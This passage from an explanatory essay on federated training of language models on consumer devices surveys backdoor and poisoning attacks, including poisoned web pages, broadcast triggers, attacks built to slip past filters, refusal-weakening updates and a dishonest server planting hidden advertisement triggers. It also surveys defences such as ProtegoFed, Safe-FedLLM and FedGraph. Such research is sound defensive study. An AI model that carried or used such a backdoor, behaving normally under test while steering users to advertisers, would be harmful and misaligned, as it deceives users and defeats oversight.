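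Phones and speakers usually train at night, so the clients in a given round may come mostly from a few time zones. This could concentrate affected devices in certain rounds. Suppose a country has 8% of a vendor's devices and 60% of its homes watch the same programme. Less than 5% of all the vendor's devices are affected, but if that country supplies half the clients in rounds that run during its night, 30% of the clients in those rounds are affected. A vendor could reduce this risk by mixing regions or spreading training over several days.

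Google's training for its wake phrase could also use sound from a broadcast. An advertisement with a phrase close to "Hey Google" might make speakers in many homes save a clip on the same evening. About 25 such clips would make up 2% of a speaker's full store of 1,260 near-activations. But the advertiser supplies only the sound, and Google's system assigns the label used to train the model. If the system correctly labels the clip as a false alarm, the model learns to ignore the advertisement.

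A backdoor needs both a trigger and a response, so text is the more plausible route. A web page can contain a question and the answer the attacker wants, and thousands of people's assistants may read the same page. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that put the cost of poisoning public training data at no more than $100. If a vendor trained a shared language model on what assistants read, an attacker could reach many honest clients at little cost.

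Devices can also agree for innocent reasons. When a new singer becomes famous, millions of keyboards learn the name in the same week, and the vendor wants the shared model to learn it too. A defence that treats every sudden agreement as an attack would block some of the most useful things federated learning can pick up.

### Filtering the data on each device

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that honest clients can use to remove poisoned examples before training if they suspect their own data is contaminated. The method builds on the observation that poisoned examples change a model differently from clean ones.

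1. Each client calculates how every one of its examples would change part of the adapter, then converts these changes into frequency patterns.
2. The client sorts the patterns into clusters, assumes that the largest cluster is clean, and sends the centre of that cluster to the server.
3. The server compares the centres from all the clients, sets aside those that differ from the main group, and returns one overall centre.
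4. Each client sorts its examples again with this centre among them and keeps only the examples that fall into the same cluster.

The exchange with the server helps clients with little data and clients whose data is mostly poisoned, which would otherwise mistake the poisoned majority for clean data. When each client ran an earlier filter on its own, the filter found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples in one set of tests.

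In the main tests, 25 clients each had 10% poisoned data. ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the backdoor's success to zero on all four datasets against all four kinds of poison. In the hardest case, its scores imply that about a quarter of the examples it discarded were clean. Those could be the examples that mattered most for an owner with an unusual dialect or an uncommon illness.

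It is less certain how well the method would work on phones. Zhao and colleagues designed it for organisations that train together, and each example requires a backward pass through a large model, which uses a lot of battery. The filter runs once, before training starts, whereas a phone collects new data every day. The method also works only if most of the data across the whole system is clean. If most clients had the same poison in their largest cluster, the server would send every client the poisoned centre as the standard.

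### Inspecting the updates

A malicious client would skip a filter on its own device, so other defences run on the server. Safe-FedLLM uses a small classifier, trained in advance to tell good adapter updates from bad ones, to estimate the probability that each client is malicious. It then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten clients, three of which trained on harmful answers. The attack was meant to weaken the shared model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, and it used no trigger. On a test of such refusals, the shared model scored 51.7 out of 100 with plain averaging and 91.9 with the best version of the defence, compared with 90.8 for a model trained without malicious clients. The defence added about five minutes to a training run of just over two and a half hours, although the best version needed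 twice as much memory.

The classifier needs the starting values of the clients' adapters, and it transfers poorly to other models. It also becomes less accurate as the updates change during training. Two of the three versions therefore stop revising each client's rating after 20 rounds, so a client that behaved well until then could presumably turn malicious and keep its good rating. The best version avoids this by having each client train a second adapter solely for inspection. But the client runs that training itself, so an attacker who controlled the device might be able to train the second adapter on harmless data.

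*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) detects malicious clients by comparing updates, because malicious clients with a common goal send updates that are more alike than those of honest clients. The server compares every pair of updates and links the two clients if their similarity exceeds 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. It then examines each client's position in the network of links and excludes those that stand out.

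With ten clients, up to four of them malicious, FedGraph caught an average of 95.5% of the malicious clients and wrongly excluded 2.33% of the honest ones. Those averages come from one task and one model. The abstract reports that FedGraph consistently reduced backdoor success to below 10%, but some results are higher, including 18% for an attack that makes the model refuse requests and 21% for one that makes it answer forbidden ones. When clients' data differed sharply, detection fell to about 85%, and to 56% for one attack. The trained models also predicted text poorly. Even with FedGraph, the model's uncertainty about the next word piece was, on average, equivalent to choosing among about 350 equally likely ones, so the results may not apply to a model that people would want to use.

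FedGraph assumes that most clients are honest and uncontaminated. If 60% of homes heard the same poisoned advertisement, their updates could form the main group, and FedGraph might exclude the homes that didn't hear it.

Attackers can also adapt to a defence that they understand. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes with only one. They argue that each type of defence misses some attacks. Filters and clipping work against updates that lie far from the honest ones but miss subtle attacks, while further training on a small set of clean data removes subtle backdoors but not strongly planted ones. An attacker can therefore aim for a backdoor that is subtle enough to get past filters and clipping but planted strongly enough to survive the further training.

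The proposed defence combines both types, and the three best combinations withstood every attack tested. The attackers in these tests knew all the honest clients' updates before sending their own, far more than a real attacker would normally know. The defence needs a trusted set of clean examples on the server, about 1% to 4% of the total training data. A vendor could get these from volunteers, but for ambient recordings the volunteers' guests would also have to agree.

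### The server cannot inspect what it cannot see

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so it hides the individual updates that Safe-FedLLM and FedGraph inspect. A vendor that uses it cannot tell whether 40 of 1,000 speakers sent nearly identical updates. ProtegoFed filters data on the device, but it too needs each client's summary separately to compare them.

Hiding updates also interferes with clipping, because the server cannot measure or shrink an update it cannot see. Honest phones can clip their own updates before hiding them, but a malicious phone would skip this step. In principle, each phone could attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is no longer than $C$. This would restore the limit of $C/n$ for each client without revealing anything else about the update, but it would require extra computing. It would not detect a group of clients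 that stay within the limit and push the model in the same direction.

As a compromise, a vendor could add up updates in small groups and compare only the group totals. But if 1% of clients were bad and each group had 20 members, about 18% of groups would contain at least one bad client. The server would have to discard many honest updates to remove a few bad ones. A total over 20 clients also hides each person less well than a total over thousands.

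The sealed hardware that Google is moving towards is a more promising solution, as long as the hardware is secure. A program inside it could inspect each update, exclude the suspicious ones and release only the total of the rest.

Some defences work without inspecting individual updates. The server can test the combined model for odd behaviour or train it further on clean data, as Fenaux and colleagues do. It can also add the random noise used for differential privacy, which helps to weaken a backdoor. In the FedGraph tests, one form of differential privacy reduced the success of all five backdoor attacks to zero, but the model then produced gibberish. With only ten clients, the noise needed to hide one client's contribution is large compared with the average update. Google's keyboard models show that predictions can remain useful despite the noise when far more people take part, but these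 studies did not measure how well that noise stops a backdoor.

In TFLlib's survey of nine federated learning platforms from industry, five do not offer secure aggregation and seven list no specific defence against poisoning. Four lack both, though two of those four are only for simulations.

### When the server is the attacker

All these defences assume that whoever runs the server wants an unpoisoned model. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, consider a server that plants advertisements. The attacker could be the vendor or a cloud company that handles the training, perhaps working with an advertiser. The server follows the normal procedure until the last step, so clients notice nothing.

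First, the server keeps some of the clients' individual updates and works out which words those clients probably trained on. A separate language model turns those words into plausible questions and answers. It also writes versions with a trigger, such as "Can you suggest a clinic?", followed by a recommendation for the advertiser's clinic. Just before release, the server trains the finished model on a mixture of the ordinary and triggered versions and sends it to everyone.

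The clients' words help to hide the attack. With invented medical questions, the advertisement appeared in 93% of triggered answers, but the quality of ordinary answers fell from 7.7 out of 10 to 4.7. With a public medical dataset, it appeared in only 32%, and quality was 5.8. With the clients' real data, which the server would not normally have, the figures were 95% and 7.5. The reconstructed questions came close to this, with figures of 95% and 7.4 in one medical test.

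In the main results, success ranged from 90% to 100%, and the server needed to reconstruct data from only 5% to 20% of the updates. But most tests had four clients, and a language model judged the quality of the answers. The adapters were also very large, with a rank of 512 or 1,024. Rank limits how many independent directions an update can reveal, so a dishonest server would learn much less from the updates in Zhao and colleagues' ten-client experiment, which used a rank of 4.

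Secure aggregation should make the reconstruction harder because the server would no longer see separate updates, unless it filled the group with fake devices. It would not prevent the final step, because the server still holds the finished model and can train it on anything, including data the company already has from other products.

A vendor could advertise more simply by putting an instruction in the assistant's prompt or changing the app, but a backdoor is easier to conceal. An outside tester who does not know the trigger sees a normal assistant, and an owner who asks for a clinic sees a helpful answer. If the glasses at Ana's dinner had contributed to such a model, her remark about epilepsy could have helped the server write convincing advertisements for a neurologist, which would then reach strangers with the same illness.

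To rule this out, owners would need proof of what happened to the model between the last round of training and its installation on their phones. Takagi and Hasegawa's proposal, in which phones check proofs of the server's work, could be a start, but only if the proofs also cover that final stage. Even a perfect record of the averaging would not show whether the vendor added an advertisement afterward.
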